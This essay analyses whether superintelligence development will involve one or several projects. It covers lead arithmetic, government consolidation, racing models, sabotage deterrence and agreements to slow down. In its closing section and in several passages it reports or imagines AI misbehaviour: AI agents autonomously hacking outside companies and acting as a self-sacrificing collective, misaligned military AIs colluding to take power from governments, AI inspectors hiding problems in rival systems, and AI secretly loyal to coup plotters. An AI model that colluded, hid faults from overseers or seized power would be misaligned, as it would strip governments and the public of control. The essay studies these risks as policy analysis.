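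*There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, stood at 64% in a copy from April 2025, apparently with only 18 traders. The answer is yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second superintelligence exists. That is a lower bar than being more powerful than all governments together. The question's author decides the outcome by personal judgement, and traders in the comments couldn't agree on what superintelligence was. The 64% is therefore a poor forecast, and shows little more than that a few interested people found a single winner plausible.

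### Ways to keep a lead from becoming decisive

To prevent a decisive advantage, Forethought has proposed overseeing the leading projects, providing cheap access to their AI, and sharing model weights (the trained parameters). The lead arithmetic gives a rough test of each proposal.

Oversight fails if it is slow. If capability doubles every half-month, an inspector who visits once a quarter finds a system up to 64 times as capable as the one at the previous visit. Inspectors would have to work inside the company and see results as they came in. They would probably need AI to interpret those results, and the leader's own AI might be the best available for that.

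Cheap access to the leader's best model reduces the gap because rivals can use it for their own research. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. The rule would achieve little if the leader could forbid customers to use the model for AI research, or if it kept most of the chips. A competitor that could rent 1,000 copies while the leader ran 30,000 would have an equally good workforce a thirtieth of the size. The rule would also force companies to sell to anyone who could pay, even if the model might be very good at hacking or designing weapons.

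Sharing weights lets rivals run the model on their own chips, so the leader can't cut them off. But the leader has to share every new model quickly. If it shares every three months, then just before each handover it is up to 1.7 times ahead at today's speed, and up to 64 times ahead with a doubling every half-month. Sharing therefore works best when progress is slow, which is when it is least needed. Sharing also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from, and a company that must give its best model to competitors has less reason to pay for the next one.

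Cotra's other proposal would limit what the leader can do with its lead, without narrowing it. Companies would have to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training it to do otherwise. An outside party would check that they complied. This would rule out sabotage and a coup. It wouldn't stop a company from lobbying, hiring its rivals' staff or winning every government contract, all of which are legal.

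While the leader is only 1.7 times ahead, all of these measures look like a heavy burden on a competitive industry. But if officials wait for clear evidence of a decisive lead, they may have to enforce the rules against the company whose AI their own investigators use.

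## What governments do to the number of projects

A government can change the number of projects faster than any market can. If the US government put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one director, the three frontier developers of late 2026 would immediately become one, regardless of how many the market could support. The government could also keep a losing developer going for years by buying from it.

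| What a state does | Usual effect on the number of projects | What could reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merges its developers | Lowers it | Staff leave and found new projects |
| Buys from several developers | Keeps it up | Most of the money goes to the leader |
| Funds a national champion | Raises it by one at most | The champion takes staff and chips from other local projects |
| Restricts chip exports | Lowers it abroad | The other country builds up its own chip industry |
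| Blocks mergers | Keeps it up | A failing developer closes instead of being bought |
| Bans agreements to slow down | May lower it | The leaders slow down separately |
| Sets safety rules | Lowers it slightly | The rules exempt small developers |

The table omits nationalisation because it doesn't necessarily change the number of projects. If a state bought three laboratories and let each decide what to train, it would own three projects.

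### The forecast of a single American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a merger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. Another chapter of *Situational Awareness* gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He finds it absurd that a government would leave such a weapon to a start-up.

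He also thinks no private company can keep out Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies, and that this alone would justify a government project. He believes chief executives shouldn't command something like a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies might not slow down when safety required it.

Aschenbrenner expected a scare, such as an AI model hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. He compared this to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. After the scare, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this required formal nationalisation. The government, the laboratories and the cloud companies might form a joint venture, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing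 or Lockheed Martin.

He expected that, without the government, rising costs and secrecy would leave "2-3 or so leading players", and that the government would reduce the number to one.

The US government may already have the legal power to reduce the number of frontier projects to one without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government used the Act to claim most of the country's AI chips, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run.

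Pooling chips is another possible reason to merge. On Chow's figures, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so three equal American developers that combined their chips would gain a little under six months of progress. If China responded by merging its own developers, as Forethought warns it might, four equal Chinese developers would gain about seven months, and the American lead would shrink by more than a month. This estimate leaves out the bureaucracy and the loss of innovation that Forethought also expects from a merger.

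### Why heavy involvement need not mean one project

Some readers of the essay objected that its premises would also apply to electricity, steel, computing and the internet, which are all essential to a modern army but never led to a Manhattan Project. Governments mostly buy such things from an open industry and keep only the last few steps secret. An enemy with plenty of electricity still can't build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls so much of the supply chain.

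On this view, the deciding question is whether a superintelligent model is more like electricity or a bomb. If a model is useful to an army only when combined with secret data and special tools, the government can secure those and leave the model alone. If the model is dangerous without them, a thief who copies its weights has the weapon. Recent events support the second possibility, at least for hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies on their own, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That is a reason to guard the weights very closely, though a state could do so at three companies as well as at one.

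Forethought accepts that the government will want to be heavily involved for national security reasons, but argues that defence contracts and public-private partnerships can achieve this without a merger. Aschenbrenner's own comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports this, since both work closely with the Pentagon but remain separate companies.

His argument from security is stronger, because the government could probably protect one site better than several. But a merger wouldn't make a project secure quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's components could end up with Chinese back doors in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan. A merged project would still have all these problems, and Forethought adds that it might attract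 earlier and more serious attacks.

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects to the forecast for a different reason. Aschenbrenner presents it as a description of what will happen whether we like it or not, but Deogin thinks that presenting it this way makes the dangerous race more likely. The forecast could still be correct if Deogin is right, because officials may well start a national project if enough of them believe that one is inevitable.

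### What has come true since 2024

| Aschenbrenner's expectation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026 | Close: Anthropic alone was selling at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter |
| A frightening demonstration | The hacking in July |
| Two or three leading developers | Three, under the four-month rule |
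| Open models lag a couple of years behind | Wrong so far: most estimates are between four and seven months |
| A merged project under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 | No public sign of one |

Aschenbrenner's premises about technology and money have held up well. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AGI by 2027 is still unproven, but AI's revenue and hacking ability have grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected.

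The error about open models matters for the forecast because, if followers stay within seven months of the leaders, merging the American developers into one project wouldn't give that project a monopoly for long. Keeping the monopoly would also require preventing copying and theft, which is why Aschenbrenner emphasizes security so much.

His premise about Washington has now been tested. A frightening incident did occur, and officials reacted within about three months, but they asked the companies to supervise themselves. This doesn't refute the forecast, because its deadline hasn't passed, but it shows that a frightening incident can lead to something much milder than a merger.

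### The position in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises that apply to each company separately. Each will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of its own board oversee the results.

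The name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore covers customer-service chatbots as well as superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The same is true of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It's a committee of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and it doesn't train models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that lets the committee enforce the accord. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity,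 and the control of models and accountability for them. This work could still lead to a recommendation to merge the laboratories, but nobody has publicly asked the advisers for one.

After a meeting on 3 December, the six companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

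The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes a memorandum that is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Crowell & Moring also count the Federal Trade Commission among the regulators investigating harms from AI. Such an investigation could cost a developer money or restrict a product, but unlike a merger case, it isn't aimed at the number of developers. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the same official enforces competition law and coordinates policy with the industry.

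Some resources are moving from the companies to the state. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says several developers have promised $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. If the figure is right, it's about 5% of what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute this year, and far too little for a national project.

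Politics could still change this. The Vice President has praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Trump has ruled out federal regulation. But the Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate the companies, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles.

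A few politicians and writers want to go much further, though no vote on a merger seems close. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to ban superintelligence, which would mean no projects at all. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes a left-wing case for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs can't be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings such demands.

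### Competition law and the agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, hoping to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

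The plaintiffs argue that the companies' deal is illegal and gives customers less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals talk about safety. The accord may make the problem worse because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns.

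Competition law would protect the number of developers if it stopped OpenAI from buying Anthropic, but it could reduce that number if it blocked an agreement to slow down. In the earlier model of competition in quality, a third firm stayed out of a market of 100 because it would have needed to spend 14.8 on quality and had only 11.1 available. If all three firms agreed to spend no more than 11 each, all three could survive. Buyers would have more developers to choose from, but the models would be worse, as the plaintiffs say.

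A slowdown would also let followers catch up. If the leaders cut their progress on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to seven, and a Chinese developer eight points behind continued at 14, it would draw level in about 14 months. Catching up would probably take longer than that, because followers learn so much from the leaders' models that they would slow down too. A court that forbids the agreement to slow down helps to keep the race expensive and the leaders ahead.

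### China and the chip controls

American export controls affect the number of Chinese projects mainly by making compute scarce and expensive. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was two to three times worse value than an equivalent Nvidia chip. If this doubled the fixed cost of competing, the Cournot example with room for four firms would have room for only three, and if it tripled the cost, there would be room for only two.

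Yet four Chinese developers were within a year of the frontier in June 2026. The model's assumptions don't hold for them, because their backers cover their losses and they can copy methods from the leaders. The controls seem to have done more to keep Chinese developers from getting within four months of the frontier than to reduce their number.

A shortage of chips also gives Beijing a reason to merge its developers. If each of the four had a tenth of the leader's compute, that alone would put each a year behind. Pooling their chips would give them four-tenths and shrink the gap to about five months. A government that saw superintelligence as a weapon might find that hard to resist. Aschenbrenner expected an all-out Chinese effort once the Communist Party took AGI seriously, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Power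 would therefore be less of an obstacle than chips.

There is no public sign that this has happened. Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek still release competing models. State money is spread out. Funds owned by Chinese city governments have invested in Z.ai, but private investors also back Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Investment from a city government doesn't put a developer under the same command as its rivals.

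A secret national project in China is possible, but it would need chips, and Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is tiny compared with Colossus 2. If several Chinese developers suddenly stopped releasing models, or lost access to chips they had been using, that would be better evidence of a national project than any official speech.

### Public money in the Gulf and Europe

Gulf governments have mostly invested in projects run by others. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Like Singapore's stake in Anthropic, this helps existing developers keep competing but doesn't add a new one. An Abu Dhabi state research institute trains its own models, called Falcon, but it wasn't among the nine frontier developers counted in June 2026.

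Europe is trying harder to add a project. France's public investment bank has backed Mistral, and in 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI data centres. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the fund would pay for about half a gigawatt. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about three times the size of the fund. Public money on this scale may keep a European developer in business, but it can't put one within four months of the frontier unless private investors add much more.

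### Whether safety rules protect the large developers

*AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that the leading companies talk about danger largely to escape competition. It compares them to railway companies that can never stop laying track, because a rival opens a faster line as soon as theirs is finished and customers can switch at almost no cost. The AI companies would love to stop, but an agreement to do so would be illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese models. A government that was frightened enough might solve both problems.

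Doctorow is right that programmers switch models easily and that some industry leaders have asked Washington to regulate them. But he also claims that the companies lose money on every new customer. Anthropic's figures for 2025 contradict this, at least for the cost of running its models, since it spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. The waiver Amodei asked for was narrow, covering certain conversations about safety. It would offer little protection from Chinese competitors, who could continue at full speed.

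Whatever the motive, a safety rule adds to the fixed cost of being a developer, which a large company can spread over more customers. Lawmakers have tried to offset this by exempting small developers from some requirements. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

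The exemption helps small companies a lot but has very little effect on the number of frontier developers. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would ruin a start-up with a budget of $100 million, but it is only about half a percent of OpenAI's projected R&D compute budget for 2025. In the Cournot example with room for four firms, a rule would have to raise the fixed cost by more than a quarter to push one of them out. Audits and incident reports are unlikely to cost that much, but security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service might.

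Delay could do more damage than paperwork. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. If such a review became compulsory and took one month for a company with experienced staff but three for a newcomer, the newcomer would lose two months to its rival, half the four-month gap between a frontier developer and a follower. An exemption for companies with low revenue would help the newcomer until its sales grew too large to qualify.

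Revenue is also an odd measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it would escape SB 53's heaviest duties even if it were the first to build superintelligence. Townhall's proposal has the opposite flaw, because it would be hardest on developers without products. It would require every frontier developer to use at least 75% of its compute to serve users. Anthropic, which used about 40% that way in 2025, could comply by doing less research, but a laboratory with no users would have to launch a product or close.

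## How power would be divided among a few projects

If three projects reached superintelligence within a few months of one another and none could overpower the others, each project's share of power would depend partly on how many copies of its model it had the chips to run. It would depend just as much on whether the projects obeyed the same government, rival governments or nobody.

### Firms, blocs and bargains

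All three frontier developers of late 2026 are American firms. If that were still true when superintelligence is developed, the US government could use each firm to check the others. Officials who suspected that one company's AI was hiding something could have a competitor's AI examine it, and if a company threatened to withhold its system, they could buy another. The firms would be a weaker check on the government, because they all need its permits and goodwill. People abroad would have the least say. A French hospital could choose among three suppliers, but a single US government order could cut it off from all of them.

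If the United States and China each took command of their own projects, they would restrain each other through spying and threats, as nuclear powers do. Inside each bloc, few people would be in a position to refuse an order, and a government whose AI did most of the work and policing would depend less on its citizens. Other countries could bargain with both sides, but they would need one bloc's AI to protect them from the other's. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ai race* warns that a race between governments, rather than firms, could make war between great powers more likely.

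Firms might also become strong enough to bargain with states. Anthropic's sales, at $68 billion a year, already exceed the tax revenue of many countries. A government that relied on a firm's AI for its defence couldn't simply give the firm orders. If there were several such firms, the government could switch suppliers, provided that switching took weeks rather than years and the firms didn't act together. It would still control the land, the electricity supply and the courts. Voters would have little influence on a deal that officials and executives negotiated in private, and small states would have little to offer the firms.

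Cotra mentions keeping several companies at the same level as one way to stop any of them from gaining this much power. She doubts anyone could engineer this precisely and warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make the AI safe.

### Why a race costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study the risks of racing. Each of n teams has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

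A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by skipping precautions.

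When no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same s and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

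s = µ/(en)

or total safety if that number is above 1. With three teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, s is two-thirds, so the chance of disaster is one in three.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
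|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here, but hostility matters more. If three very hostile teams know all about one another, merging two of them lowers the risk from 53% to 42%, while halving the hostility among all three lowers it to 32%.

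Knowing about rivals' progress also raises the risk, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions. Because of public rankings such as Epoch AI's index, today's developers are closest to the last column. But projects can't verify an agreement without knowing what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

Extra teams sometimes make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

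Some of the model's assumptions favour a single project. A lone team has no rivals, so it would choose total safety and never cause a disaster. This holds only if enough caution always prevents disaster, which nobody has shown for superintelligence. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that competing teams also have a reason to be safe, at least in some respects, because their systems have to work in the real world. Customers won't buy an agent that deletes their files, for example. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

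Armstrong and colleagues mention that hostility could vary from one pair of competitors to another. An American firm may well mind losing to a Chinese project more than to another American one. If so, a merger of American firms would end the less hostile rivalries.

The model also includes only the winner's safety, which makes sense if the first AI determines the outcome. If several projects reach superintelligence, each can cause a disaster. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%, unless the projects could contain one another's failures.

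### What several projects protect against

Forethought takes racing seriously, but its best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It holds this view loosely, and is more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good.

Competing projects have a strong reason to sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project could keep its best system to itself, and everyone else would go without abilities that could change their lives. Competitors also employ people who can recognise misconduct at another laboratory and would benefit from exposing it.

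A coup would be harder with several projects than with one. Someone planning a coup might train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, and with a single project there would be fewer outside experts able to detect this. The project would also face no commercial pressure to release its most advanced system, so the plotters could keep it for themselves. Because there is only one president, Forethought expects a single project to be more closely tied to the White House than each of several would be, which would leave fewer independent people whose refusal could stop a coup.

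This protection depends on the projects being close in capability. Suppose plotters have a 10% chance of capturing any given project. If they need to capture all three, they succeed 0.1% of the time. If capturing one is enough, they succeed 27% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one project.

Designers of a single project could copy some of the benefits of competition. They could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, since a government can repeal a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. It also asks what would make a very powerful project obey them.

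Racing is the main drawback of having several projects. Forethought thinks regulation could limit the damage, and that competition also rewards some safety work. Amodei (2026) gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low and that a company can set an example from second place.

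The effect on security is harder to judge. Several projects have more separate security systems that can fail. But some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size, so a very large merged project could have more of them than several smaller ones. Forethought expects a merger to do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would want the merged project's models even more.

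### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence might try to stop the project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a strategy on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects sabotage, that should deter them all from trying.

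Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence and has far less clear rules of engagement. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, to stop something that its rival hasn't finished and may not be attempting.

Deterrence between rival projects relies heavily on each side knowing how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the strategy's designers admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't detect a better training method. In a fast takeoff, a spy's report or a quarterly inspection could also be badly out of date before anyone confirmed it.

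*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related point. Deterrence assumes that others can detect and interrupt progress at some stage, and that doing so will keep anyone from building smarter-than-human systems. If most of the remaining progress came from ideas that fit on a memory stick, bombing a data centre would only delay that progress.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as one promising strategy but expects it to slow AI rather than stop it. It also warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Good security against theft would thus also leave a frightened rival with fewer options short of a missile strike.

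AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that superintelligence gives states a reason for conflict whether or not they adopt MAIM. That is probably right, so rejecting the doctrine wouldn't remove the danger of an attack. But it doesn't show that the threats would work as deterrents. With more than two blocs, a state that can't tell who hacked its data centre may also retaliate against the wrong bloc.

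Between firms in one country, sabotage is simply a crime. American companies would have to restrain a leading competitor in other ways.

### Alliances against a leader

Two equal trailing projects that pooled their chips would gain 3.6 months, by the same arithmetic as for a national merger, which is enough to overtake a leader three months ahead. If AI research became ten times as fast, pooling would gain them only about 11 days, while a leader that kept 30% of its progress secret would still be about a month ahead by the earlier calculation. So an alliance should form before research speeds up.

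Alliances can also strengthen the largest project. If three projects have equally good models and 50%, 30% and 20% of the chips, the two smaller ones can together match the largest, but if the largest wins over the smallest with a good offer, that alliance has 70%. The smallest project may then have influence out of proportion to its share of the chips, because the other two both need it. Once one project has more than half the chips, no alliance of the others can match its share.

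A merger is harder to reverse than an alliance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because merging usually reduces the danger in their model. But both mergers in the example leave two projects, evenly balanced in one case and with a dominant leader in the other, so the number of projects left is a poor guide to whether a merger is safe.

### Whether a few can agree to slow down

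Economists have a standard way to work out when rivals will keep an agreement. Suppose that n projects share a benefit M equally each month. A project that cheats takes all of M for k months, until the others notice, and after that nobody gets anything. If each project values next month at δ times this month, it keeps the agreement as long as

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

because cheating is worth M(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) and cooperating is worth M/(n(1 − δ)). A δ of 0.9 would suit a race that has a 10% chance of ending in any given month.

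| Projects in the agreement | Longest delay in catching a cheat, in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

A few projects can therefore keep an agreement more easily than many, because each has more to lose. Even with only three projects, though, they would have to discover cheating within three months for the agreement to hold. The calculation is optimistic when applied to superintelligence, because a project that used three months of undetected cheating to get beyond its rivals' reach would no longer have to fear them.

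The same arithmetic applies to firms that agree to keep prices high, which is why courts are suspicious of such agreements. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output, without considering the competitors' reasons. A company may pause on its own, but the commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties that could make a joint pause work would also help a court find an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' association that had claimed competitive bidding endangered the public. A law that required everyone to pause at the same threshold would largely solve the problem, because obeying a law does not count as conspiring with competitors.

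The 2026 campaign to slow AI development has tested whether a few developers can agree. Felstead reports that Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A group of 50 companies would be unlikely to agree so quickly.

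Carrying out the plan has been slower.

| Step proposed in September | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it, but Mowshowitz says laboratories aren't giving the full access they promised |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Separate promises under the White House accord, and no public agreement on a speed limit |
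| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian states | A planned US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) named competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. None of these depends much on whether there are three companies or six.

On 30 November, Amodei asked for a law instead. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier companies, and Amodei gives no figures for the capability thresholds for government intervention. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* suggests the proposal is an attempt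 to protect established companies, partly by restricting open models. Exempting small companies would address part of that criticism, but developers of open frontier models would still face the restrictions.

Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

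Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

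Outsiders can't easily confirm even the small delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the company released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn while calling for a slower pace, and it hasn't yet given up much that its competitors could take.

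OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also praises competition for preventing a concentration of power. The two companies thus agree on a good deal, but neither essay binds the other company.

Chinese competition would also limit what an agreement among American firms could achieve. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Chinese developers are only about seven months behind on average. He wants to keep the export controls, which would help preserve the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States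 is serious. A deal with China would involve two governments rather than three companies, but the governments are more hostile to each other, and in the racing model that hostility can easily outweigh the benefit of having fewer competitors.

### When the systems cooperate with one another

All of these checks assume that each AI system works for its owner. Cotra imagines that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers never intended. Even if their aims differed, the two systems might cooperate to take power from both governments, leaving them in control only on paper, because each system could expect to gain more from a deal than from continued obedience. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes such a deal.

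The best evidence that AI systems can cooperate against instructions involves agents from a single company. Amodei writes that in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. The incident shows that agents can act together in ways their developer didn't intend, but not that rival companies' systems would do so. Agents from one company have far more in common than an American and a Chinese system would.

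Cotra expects different projects to train their systems in broadly similar ways, which could give them similar faults. Distillation may also pass some of a leader's faults to its followers. Suppose three companies' systems inspect a fourth company's system, and each has a 10% chance of missing or hiding a serious problem. All three would fail together one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the same fault caused every failure. In that case, the second and third inspections would add no protection.

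Developers could make cooperation between rival systems less likely by training them differently and preventing them from communicating. But followers save money by copying the leaders, and a company's AI can't inspect a competitor's without some contact.
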